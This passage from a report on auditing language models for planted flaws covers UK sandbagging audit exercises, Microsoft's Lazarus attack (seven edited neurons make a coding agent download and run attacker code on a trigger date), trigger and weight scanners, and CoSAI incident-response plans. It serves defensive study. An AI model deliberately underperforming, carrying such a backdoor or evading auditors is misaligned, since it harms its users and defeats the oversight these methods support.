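The team that plants the flaw (the red team) should have no contact with the auditors (the blue team), and a third person should act as referee. The UK institute required its blue team to disclose any accidental exposure to the red team's work. A company's red team would need to keep its training files and messages where the auditors can't see them. Before the audit starts, the referee should confirm that the flaw works and set the standard for a correct answer. In the UK exercise, an underperforming model had to score at least ten percentage points better on at least one test once the red team unlocked its full ability.

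Auditors need clean models to measure false alarms, and these should go through the same kind of processing as the altered ones. In Balappanawar and colleagues' medical round, fine-tuning left extra components in the altered model that the clean one lacked, so auditors could tell the two apart without finding the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning the clean model on harmless data would have avoided this. Auditors also shouldn't know how many models are clean, or they can work out some answers by elimination.

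The scoring should reward teams for reporting how confident they really are. To win the UK exercise, the blue team had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for each underperforming model and at 50% or less for each clean one. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. Deducting the squared error of each probability would discourage exaggeration. A team that says it is 95% sure a clean model has been altered would lose 0.90 points, compared with 0.36 if it says it is only 60% sure.

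Auditors should have the access and time they would have in a real case. A bank that rents a hosted model should start its auditors with only query access and the number of hours it would pay for. It can then give them the weights, and later the training data, and record what they find at each stage. The UK exercise added access in this way and did not tell the blue team its score between phases. The difference between stages helps the bank judge how much an audit clause is worth when it negotiates a contract. A supplier won't let a customer tamper with its product for practice, so the bank would have to use an open model instead.

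The flaws should differ in what they do, how narrow their triggers are and how the red team plants them. Organisers should spend their budget on more models before they add more teams. If auditors find the flaws in 12 of 20 altered models, the exact 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is still wide, at 36% to 81%. To show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 10%, they would have to examine 29 clean models without a false alarm. Few organisations could afford this with human teams, so a sensible compromise is to run automated auditors on dozens of models and human teams on a handful, including some that the automated auditors got wrong.

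### Are planted flaws like real ones?

One objection to all these exercises is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add the flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an obvious trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the changes are concentrated in the weights, so auditors who have the original model can isolate them. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit. A fault that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. Auditors in an exercise are also alert, whereas people who audit one clean model after another may stop looking as hard.

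Planted flaws may also be harder to find than accidental ones, because a red team designs them to defeat the auditors. The AI Security Institute suggests that a model that decided to deceive its testers would probably have to reason about when to do so, and that auditors might detect this reasoning. The institute's red team had directly trained its models to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues add that a model capable of such reasoning might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

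Much of this objection concerns faults that nobody intended. An attacker who tampers with a model does much the same thing as a red team, so the exercises are more realistic for tampering than for accidental misalignment. But attackers may have more time and better data, and they don't have to follow the exercise's rules. The UK institute's red team, for example, could not train its models to defeat tools that inspect internal activity. Attackers can also plant a flaw during pre-training. Later training then hides some of its traces, but may also weaken it. But an attacker who can only put documents on the web has much less control than a red team that has the model's weights.

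These differences don't all skew an exercise's results in the same direction, so there is no general correction for them. Their effects can be large. In *AuditBench*, changing only the training method more than doubled the agent's average success rate. A detection rate therefore needs to come with a description of the flaws and how the red team planted them. Developers could also test their auditors on real faults. If a fault was discovered only after release, the developer could give the affected checkpoint to auditors who haven't heard about the fault and see whether they find it.

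## Checking the weights: Microsoft's neuron edit and the scanners

An auditor who has a model's weights can check those numbers for tampering without first making the model misbehave. The changes may be very small. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker who can edit a model's weights can plant a working backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network.

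### Fewer than ten neurons

The team, all at Microsoft, calls the method Lazarus. It needs no training run. The attacker chooses a trigger and a short command. In the team's example, an AI agent works normally until it sees the date 1 January 2027 in its terminal, then downloads and runs the attacker's code. The command can be short because the downloaded program carries out the rest of the attack, using whatever access the agent has.

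In the main test, the team edited seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model. When the trigger was present, the model produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of recorded agent sessions. In more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger, it never produced the command. Results were less consistent on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Chinese model, where the success rate for one type of trigger was 51% or 84%, depending on how many examples the team used to prepare the edit.

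Ordinary evaluation would not have exposed the change. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 65.8% of problems and the two edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. The scores barely changed because the edited neurons do almost nothing until the trigger appears.

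The researchers measured the success rates by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions. They did not let triggered agents run freely, so the rates may differ in real use. An attacker also has to match the command format a particular agent program expects. When the researchers tried to cover many formats with one edit, the edit worked 75% and 26% of the time in two formats they had prepared for, and 40% of the time in one they had not.

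Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Attackers would need a way to change the stored weights, such as a stolen account or a compromised storage system. But they might not need much expertise, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026 when Microsoft's researchers set it to work on the problem.

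The supply-chain risk predates Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### Comparing a model with its original

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base, the model its supplier says it came from. Help Net Security reports that the company wants this done before deployment and after each update. The buyer should download the base from its original developer, because a dishonest supplier could provide a doctored one. Software then subtracts one set of weights from the other, neuron by neuron.

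What counts as suspicious depends on what the supplier claims to have done. If it claims to have changed nothing, any difference needs explaining. If it has fine-tuned the model, or quantised it (stored the weights less precisely to save memory), most of the weights will differ slightly. An edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons by a large amount, so they stand out from the rest.

The comparison has to look for outliers, because a few large changes barely affect the average. Suppose fine-tuning has changed each of 12,000 neurons by 1%, and an attacker has also changed seven of them by 100%. The average change is then about 1.06%, too close to 1% to stand out, but ranking the neurons by how much they changed would put those seven at the top.

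A developer can check its own models more strictly by requiring the copy in service to match the final checkpoint exactly. If an insider edited a few neurons between training and release, the model would fail this test.

Comparing weights works much less well against backdoors planted by training. Fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples can change many weights slightly, as legitimate fine-tuning does, and the buyer has no untampered version of the fine-tuned model to compare it with. If the base model was already poisoned, both copies contain the backdoor and the comparison won't reveal it. An attacker who knows about the check could also try spreading an edit over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues tested detection only on their own kind of edit, so their results don't show how well this would work.

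### What a hash and a signature establish

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, a hash can replace the neuron-by-neuron comparison. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 256-bit number from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. A buyer who hashes a downloaded model and gets the number the developer published can be confident that the file is identical to the developer's.

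The weak point is how the buyer gets the correct hash. An attacker who can replace the model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a secret that the attacker doesn't have.

1. The developer generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key somewhere buyers can trust.
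2. When the model is ready, the developer computes the hash of the weights file and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The buyer downloads the file and the signature, and computes the hash again from the file it received.
4. The buyer's software uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. If someone has changed either the file or the signature, the check fails.

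A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show what the weights do. If an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and the developer signs the weights after training, the signed file contains the backdoor and every unaltered copy will pass the check.

The same limit applies to Lazarus. The signature no longer matches if an outsider edits a signed model on a download site, but it does match if an insider edits the model the day before signing. A thief who steals the private key can sign anything, and so can an employee whose job includes signing releases.

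Many buyers download a smaller quantised copy or someone else's fine-tune instead of the developer's file, and the original signature does not cover either. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records where a model came from, which earlier versions it descends from and how it was fine-tuned. They name two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate photographs and video and now also covers models and their training data. A buyer can use the manifest to identify who made each change, but has to trust each of those signers. A check at download can't catch a change made later on the buyer's own server, so the buyer has to repeat the check.

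Microsoft is developing signatures for Foundry, its platform for building and hosting AI applications. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, lists them alongside provenance checks, a restriction to trusted publishers and automated analysis of weights. Foundry already offers malware scanning for prominent models. Microsoft says this differs from searching for backdoors, because malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, and poisoned weights don't contain any.

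### Asking AI agents to inspect the weights

Often there is no trusted original, because the supplier may not have declared one or the developer may suspect its own training run. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested whether the weights alone would reveal a Lazarus edit. They assembled 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three base models, and 103 public checkpoints they had not edited.

They first had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit each checkpoint. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint. It could run the checkpoint and inspect its weights, but had no information about the attack.

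| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported an edit. Astra never declared a model clean, so a buyer could not have used it to approve one for deployment. Opus did declare some checkpoints clean, but a third of those had a backdoor.

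After studying how the AI auditors had spotted edits, the researchers turned some of the clues into a conventional detector. It combines five measurements, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours'. On 66 checkpoints held back for testing, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The exact 95% confidence intervals are 77% to 98% for detection and 2% to 26% for false alarms.

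Even those intervals are probably too optimistic, because the detector was trained and tested on edited checkpoints from the same three base models and the same attack. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the detector would work on other models or attacks.

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, raised a similar objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He said that Microsoft's article recommending AI auditors gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the research, presents the threat as detectable by frontier agents. The research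 paper does give test rates, so his first complaint applies only to rates in real use, but his point about attackers who adapt remains unanswered.

False alarms would also be a serious burden for a large public model site. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them contain a Lazarus edit. At the published rates, the conventional detector would flag about 91 edited models and 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged model in 100 would be edited. If Astra then checked only the flagged models, and the two methods made their mistakes independently, about 67 edited models and 94 clean ones would remain, which is a manageable number to investigate. But both methods examine the same weights, so they may well make the same mistakes, and Astra's false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm.

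### Scanning for the trigger

Other scanners look for the trigger that activates a backdoor, so that an investigator can confirm the backdoor by running the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, relies on language models memorising some of their training data. A model that has learned a backdoor from poisoned examples can often be prompted to reproduce them, including the trigger.

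This avoids trying every possible string, which would take thousands of years even for a three-token trigger. The scanner extracts text from the model, looks for recurring fragments, and tests the most promising ones as triggers. It checks whether a fragment changes the model's likely outputs and whether it produces an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a prompt affects how the model processes the others. In many backdoored models, the trigger's words influence one another strongly but have little connection to the rest of the prompt. AI News describes this as a sign that the backdoor has its own pathway through the model.

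The scanner runs the model without retraining it, and needs the model's files but not the training data, a clean copy or any knowledge of what the attacker wanted. According to AI News, the researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models. On the simpler task, where the trigger always produced the same text, it found 36 of 41 backdoors, or about 88%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it works best when the output is fixed like this, and that Microsoft does not consider it a cure-all. A trigger for insecure code is harder to recognise because the code is different each time.

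The method also requires that the attacker used poisoned examples and that the model memorised them. Lazarus changes the weights directly, so there may be no such examples to extract. Memorisation can be weak even when a backdoor is planted by training, as another team found when it tried the scanner on its own backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tests a defender who knows what behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. The researchers built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous messages as safe, and others turned hostile in tone or criticised a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the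 same data without the poisoned examples. The defender has the weights of the model being checked, but not the training data or a clean model for comparison.

The researchers tried three methods that use the model's internal mathematics to adjust a string until it produces the bad behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's refusals. These are false alarms in a search for backdoors because they work whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

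A much simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so the experiment shows only that a tester who tried the trigger would recognise it. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one of them, a random list of 24,000 has only a 24% chance of including it. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take 15 million runs, which a large company could afford, but there are too many phrases of several words to test them all. When the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, there may be no specific string to list.

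Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest that a defender who can't find the trigger may still notice side effects of the poisoning, since some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general or gave unusual results on a test of truthfulness. Either sign is a reason to look more closely, but poor safety training can also make a model easy to jailbreak.

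### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that works without a list of triggers or a suspicion about the behaviour. The researchers start with a public model they assume to be clean, which need not be the one the suspect model was built from. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where their activity differs most.

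The differences also appear on prompts related to the trigger. One of the researchers' own models quoted Voldemort when a prompt declared obsessive love for Harry Potter. Its activity also differed from the imitator's on some other prompts about the books. An auditor who saw several Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list would know to search for a trigger on that subject, even if none of those prompts set off the backdoor.

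The team tested models from several families, including four in which it had planted backdoors and four backdoored models built by other researchers. It also looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, deliberate underperformance in one model and cheating on coding tasks in another. For each model, the method ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers scored the top ten groups from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when more of the relevant groups appeared and when they ranked higher. For the eight backdoored models, one version of the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

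These scores measure how useful the list is to an auditor, not how often the method detects a backdoor. Even a clean model has ten highest-ranked groups, so a person still has to decide whether they look suspicious. An AI model with no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers made the task somewhat easier by asking for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to cover those subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for one bank's internal project names.

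Haselhorst and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. They found that the attacker could not hide the signal this way without weakening the backdoor. Other evasions may work better, but few of the scanners have been tested even this much against an attacker who adapts.

### Backdoors without a separate mechanism

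Many scanners rely on a backdoor leaving something distinctive inside the model. That is true of Lazarus, which changes identifiable neurons, and often of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. But other researchers reported in February 2026 that some backdoors work through circuits the model already uses for ordinary tasks. A scanner designed to detect a separate pathway could miss these.

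A backdoor that shares its neurons with useful work would also be harder to remove, because deleting those neurons damages that work too. One established defence deletes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. Zeng and colleagues note that this would make Lazarus's neurons candidates for deletion, though they don't claim that any particular deletion rule would remove the backdoor.

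Published defences have a mixed record against attacks they were not designed for. Six of them mostly failed against BadBone, a backdoor attack on image models. Researchers have done more of this work on image models than on language models. Many of the older methods look for a small pattern that forces the model to give one fixed label, which doesn't describe an agent that composes a command one token at a time.

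IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on detecting tampered models through its TrojAI programme. Teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen, which is a stronger test than checking a detector on one's own backdoors. The programme's final report, published in 2026, describes two main approaches: analysing the weights for statistical signs of tampering, and reconstructing possible triggers. It also discusses "natural" Trojans, inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with. They cause the same difficulty as the jailbreaks in ToxScreen, because finding a string that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that someone planted it. The report treats existing detection methods as useful, with some problems still unsolved.

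### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners could improve on these results, but only up to a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this limit for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as sorting loan applications into approvals and rejections.

Their result for black-box access assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, a malicious supplier can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find through queries. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered version has a negligible chance of finding an input on which they disagree. The supplier, however, can slightly change any input to get the answer it wants.

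The proof relies on digital signatures, which are also used to protect weights files. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid signature made with the supplier's private key. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without that key, so testers can't find such an input, however many prompts they try.

The result for white-box access covers only certain simple networks, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker trains the network honestly and tampers only with the choice of those numbers. Assuming a particular cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient test can then distinguish the altered network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data.

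If the assumptions hold, no practical scanner can catch every backdoor by examining a model's answers, and for those simple networks, full access to the weights wouldn't help either. A buyer should therefore distrust any product that claims to certify an arbitrary model as free of backdoors.

The theorem proves that an attacker can construct some undetectable backdoors, but it doesn't establish that backdoors in real language models are undetectable. Lazarus, for example, can often be detected. The white-box proof does not cover the large models now in use, whose developers train the weights throughout the network. The black-box proof applies to any classifier, but it guarantees only that the backdoor is hidden from testers who can't see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice that part of the model was checking signatures.

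This protection also limits the attacker, because the backdoor in the black-box proof needs an input that only the attacker can make, and the attacker must get that input to the model each time. Many practical attacks need a trigger that appears without the attacker supplying it, such as a date, a customer's name or a request to edit the Linux kernel. Anyone can type those into a prompt, so a tester who guesses the right one will see the misbehaviour.

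Finally, the proof covers only what a tester can compute from the model. Even when the weights look normal, an investigation can still find tampering through access logs, an unexplained gap between two checkpoints or a colleague who saw someone change the file.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft therefore also advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, in case its model has a backdoor. The damage from a Lazarus attack depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how many neurons the attacker changed.

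In the 2027 example, the agent has to reach the attacker's server, download a program, run it and find something worth stealing. Restricting outgoing network traffic to a list of approved addresses would stop the download. If the agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, a program that does get through can reach very little. Keeping passwords and production systems away from the agent leaves less to steal. Microsoft also recommends requiring human approval for commands with serious consequences and logging the agent's commands, file changes and network connections.

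These precautions make agents less convenient, since people use agents largely because they can work for hours without supervision. Someone who has to approve 200 commands a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for a few kinds of action, such as running downloaded code or changing permissions. An organisation can test its precautions by installing a backdoored model in an isolated copy of its system and seeing what the model manages to do. Zeng and colleagues recommend that companies supplying agent platforms run this kind of test as well as testing for malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

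Permissions offer much less protection when an agent can do harm with the access its job requires. A coding assistant must be able to write code, and a sandbox won't stop it from adding a subtle flaw that a programmer later approves and installs. For that kind of backdoor, the organisation still depends on reviewing the agent's work.

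## Writing and rehearsing a response plan: the CoSAI framework and the French exercise

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage a backdoor can do. Once somebody finds the backdoor, the organisation still has to decide whether to switch the model off, what to run in its place and which of the model's past work to check. A response plan settles as many of these decisions as possible in advance, and an exercise tests whether staff can carry them out.

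CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a template for a response plan. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS. The incidents its framework covers range from leaked data to jailbreaks, and include poisoned training data and backdoors.

### A plan in five phases

CoSAI based the framework on SP 800-61r3, NIST's 2025 guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Earlier editions described response as a sequence of steps. The 2025 revision organises the work under six functions that run all year: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI adapts each function to AI. Under "govern", for instance, an organisation decides who may put new weights into production, and under "identify" it keeps an inventory of its datasets, models and prompts.

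The plan has five phases. In preparation, the organisation lists every model it has in production, gives named people authority to act and holds rehearsals. During detection and analysis, staff watch for odd behaviour, collect reports from users and suppliers, and judge how serious the problem is. Containment limits the harm, perhaps by disabling the model's tools or going back to an earlier version. In eradication and recovery, engineers remove the cause, test the repaired model and return it to service gradually. The last phase is a review, which CoSAI wants within one or two weeks of the incident's resolution.

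Hidden triggers make most of these phases harder. Staff can't notice behaviour that hasn't appeared yet, and the statistics CoSAI suggests monitoring, such as drift in a model's outputs, would hardly change if the model misbehaved for one customer in a thousand. Blocking bad prompts quickly contains many incidents, but only if responders know which prompts to block. CoSAI advises teams to try to reproduce the attack before returning a model to service. A team that doesn't know the trigger will probably fail, whether or not the backdoor is still there.

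Microsoft describes a general timetable for AI incidents. Its responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the fix to related cases over the next 24 hours and repair the underlying cause later. They also keep watching after each fix, because a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Watching is sensible for faults that appear at random, but with a backdoor, a quiet period may only mean that the trigger date hasn't arrived.

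### Who can take the model offline

In CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out. The commander consults the legal team and keeps the communications staff informed. Organisations should adapt the table to their own structure, and in particular decide whether the commander can act outside working hours before a lawyer has replied.

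The commander may have only a few odd outputs as evidence. CoSAI recommends setting thresholds for such decisions in advance but leaves each organisation to choose them. A bank might decide, for example, that if two engineers independently judge a flaw in login code to be deliberate, the coding assistant immediately loses access to that code but can keep working elsewhere until the bank knows more. Microsoft argues that raising an unnecessary alarm does little harm compared with raising a necessary one late, which is a good reason to set the first threshold low and reserve a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

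The sample table makes the AI engineer responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. This is a weakness when the suspect might be an insider, because the person who trained the model could end up investigating their own work. The organisation should appoint an investigator from outside the training team, with separate access to the logs and checkpoints.

### Which logs and weights to keep

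CoSAI recommends recording each prompt and response, with the time, the user, the model version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used. Investigators also need the system prompt and the other settings in use at the time. They can't recreate a missing response by asking the question again, because the model may answer differently.

CoSAI suggests logging the model's name and version, partly to detect an unauthorised swap, but someone who swaps the weights file can leave the name unchanged. The log should therefore include the file's hash, and nobody who can change the file should be able to change the log.

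CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before they contain the incident. Following that order literally could leave a harmful model running while a very large file copies. Cutting off requests to the model doesn't change its weights, so responders can do that first and then copy the weights before anyone replaces the file.

A developer should also keep older weights to compare with the suspect ones, including at least the approved release, a checkpoint from the end of each training stage and the previous generation of the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 20 saved versions would need about 40 terabytes, which any large developer can afford. Saving the weights at each of 100,000 training steps would take about 200,000 terabytes.

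Conversation logs contain customers' private material. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs and delete them quickly to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Before an incident, a company has to choose between protecting privacy and keeping evidence, since it can't recover deleted logs.

### A playbook that ends after detection

CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks, written in a format that security software can run. The one for poisoned training data has only two working steps. First, a program checks the dataset for odd labels or an unexpected shift in its make-up, and scores how anomalous individual items look. A person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook ends after this step, whatever the person concludes.

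CoSAI does label the poisoning sample a detection playbook, and the format allows one playbook to start another, but this one doesn't. The sample for prompt injection is much fuller. Depending on how the malicious instruction arrived, that playbook quarantines the user's session, filters the retrieved document or disables the agent, then alerts the security team and logs the incident. A company that copied the poisoning sample unchanged would have no instruction to stop training on the data, preserve a copy of it or tell anyone.

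The scan could miss a hidden trigger for several reasons. A few hundred poisoned documents among a billion are far too few to change the dataset's overall make-up, and ordinary web text has no labels to check. Scoring documents one by one may miss poison written in fluent prose, and if an attacker edited the weights directly, there would be nothing in the data to find.

A crude filter might flag a million documents, and one person reviewing them at a minute each would need more than eight years of full-time work. The reviewer also compares the flagged documents with known patterns, so a new kind of poisoning could pass review even if the scan caught it. Somebody could then record the poisoned dataset as clean at the end of the playbook.

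A developer could improve the playbook by testing the scan. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them. If the scan finds 90 of 100 planted samples, the developer has a detection rate for that kind of poison, though not for others. The developer must remove all 100 before training so that they don't poison the model.

The playbook also needs separate steps for each outcome of the review. If poisoning is likely, engineers should stop any training on the dataset, save a copy as evidence and find every model already trained on it. If reviewers find nothing, they should record which kinds of poisoning the scan could have detected.

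### Choosing a checkpoint to go back to

CoSAI tells responders to roll back to "secure versions" of a model or retrain from "trusted baselines", but its recovery steps don't explain how to identify either. Suppose a developer collects training data in January, trains a model in March, fine-tunes it in April and releases it in May. The following February, a customer discovers that the model adds a hidden flaw to one kind of code. Which version is safe to restore depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

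| What happened | Version to go back to | Suspect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The January data contained poisoned web pages | An older model, if its training data did not contain the same pages | All, from the first internal use in March |
| Someone poisoned the April fine-tuning data | The checkpoint from the end of March, fine-tuned again on clean data | All since April |
| Someone edited the weights in service in September | The May release, if its hash matches the approved one | Those since September |
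| Someone edited the system prompt in December | The same weights with the November prompt | Those since December |

Engineers often fix a bad update to ordinary software by restoring the previous version. That would work here for the September and December changes but not for the poisoned data, because every release since May would contain the backdoor.

The older model in the first row also needs checking, because developers reuse web data and the poisoned pages may have been online long before January. If the developer recorded where and when it collected each document, it can search the older dataset for the same pages. Without those records, it may have no model of its own that it can confidently call safe.

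An early checkpoint from the March run might be clean. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over a 30-day run, the model would have trained on about 100 of them by day 12. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor. The developer could perhaps remove the poisoned documents and restart from an early checkpoint, saving several days of computing, but it couldn't put a half-trained model into service while the training finished.

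Responders in February won't know which row of the table applies, though checking the hash and the prompt history will quickly rule some out. Until they have ruled out poisoned data, they should treat everything since March as suspect and use a replacement that doesn't share the March training data. The replacement might be another developer's model, or people doing the work by hand for a while.

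### Nine months of suspect code

The period from the beginning of May to the beginning of February is nine months, the same interval Banerjee and Aarne use in a fictional scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI developer, learn how its data filters work and fill public code repositories with material that gets through. The coding agent trained on this material adds subtle flaws only when it detects signs that it is working on American software, and it adds so few that its code looks no worse than usual.

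The developer's researchers discover this nine months after release. By then, banks, defence contractors and government agencies have used the agent. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

This is a worst case, and Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate how much work it would create. As a smaller hypothetical example, suppose one company's agent wrote 10 million lines in those nine months and a security reviewer can check 300 lines an hour. Reviewing everything would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years for one person. If investigators identified the trigger and found that it was present for only 5% of the code, the review would take about ten months.

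Knowing the trigger therefore matters a great deal for the clean-up, even after the company has stopped using the model. The scenario assumes that defenders can't separate good code from bad, but a developer that had found the backdoor might well know which American markers set it off. Reviewers could start with code that contains those markers and protects something important. They would still have trouble telling planted flaws from the ordinary mistakes AI models make, but this hardly matters for the clean-up, because the company has to fix both.

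The company can narrow the search only if it kept the right records. If its logs go back 90 days, it can look for the trigger in only about a third of the nine months. It also needs to know which code the agent wrote. Unless it labelled AI-written changes so that it can find them in its code history, it has to consider everything its programmers changed since May.

Training data is another output to trace, along with code. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a secret loyalty this way. If the developer released a successor in November and trained it partly on the older model's outputs, that successor is a poor choice of replacement until someone has checked it.

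### Who has to be told

The developer needs to warn everyone who runs the weights, including cloud hosts and companies that have fine-tuned their own versions. A host can stop serving a model to all its customers at once, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. For those people, the developer should publish the hashes of the affected files and a warning that models derived from those files may contain the same backdoor.

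Whether to publish the trigger is a harder decision, because customers could use it to search their logs and find the damage, but strangers could use it to attack anyone still running the model. Telling hosts and large customers privately a few days before the public announcement seems a reasonable compromise, unless attackers are already using the backdoor widely.

Competitors may need a warning too, because the same poisoned web page can end up in several companies' training data. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can exchange such information. They worry that existing antitrust exemptions may not cover rivals' discussions of data poisoning, so they ask for explicit legal protection. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for an information-sharing centre, but that centre would serve critical infrastructure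 sectors that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

Reporting laws for AI developers don't always apply as soon as someone discovers a backdoor. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their most advanced models within five days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, they have two days. The code lists theft of a model's weights as an example of a breach but doesn't specifically mention altering them, though an intruder's changes to the weights could well count as a serious breach.

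California's SB 53 has a clause on unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but it applies only if the modification results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The clause would not cover a backdoor that has so far only weakened a bank's software. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for the incidents it covers.

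The bank may have duties of its own. CoSAI lists the EU's rules on personal data, financial firms and critical infrastructure, and notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws. CoSAI treats an attack on a model's integrity as a breach, but whether a regulator would agree depends on the law and on what the attacker did. CoSAI advises companies to ask a lawyer, which is much better done while writing the plan than during an incident.

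### The French exercise

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, rehearsed an attack on AI systems in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the international AI Action Summit. According to ANSSI's report on the event, *AI & Cyber* (2025), about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers. The organisers mixed AI specialists, security experts and crisis managers in each crisis room because they thought the AI and cybersecurity communities didn't work together enough. Two facilitators led each room, one experienced in crisis management and one expert in AI security.

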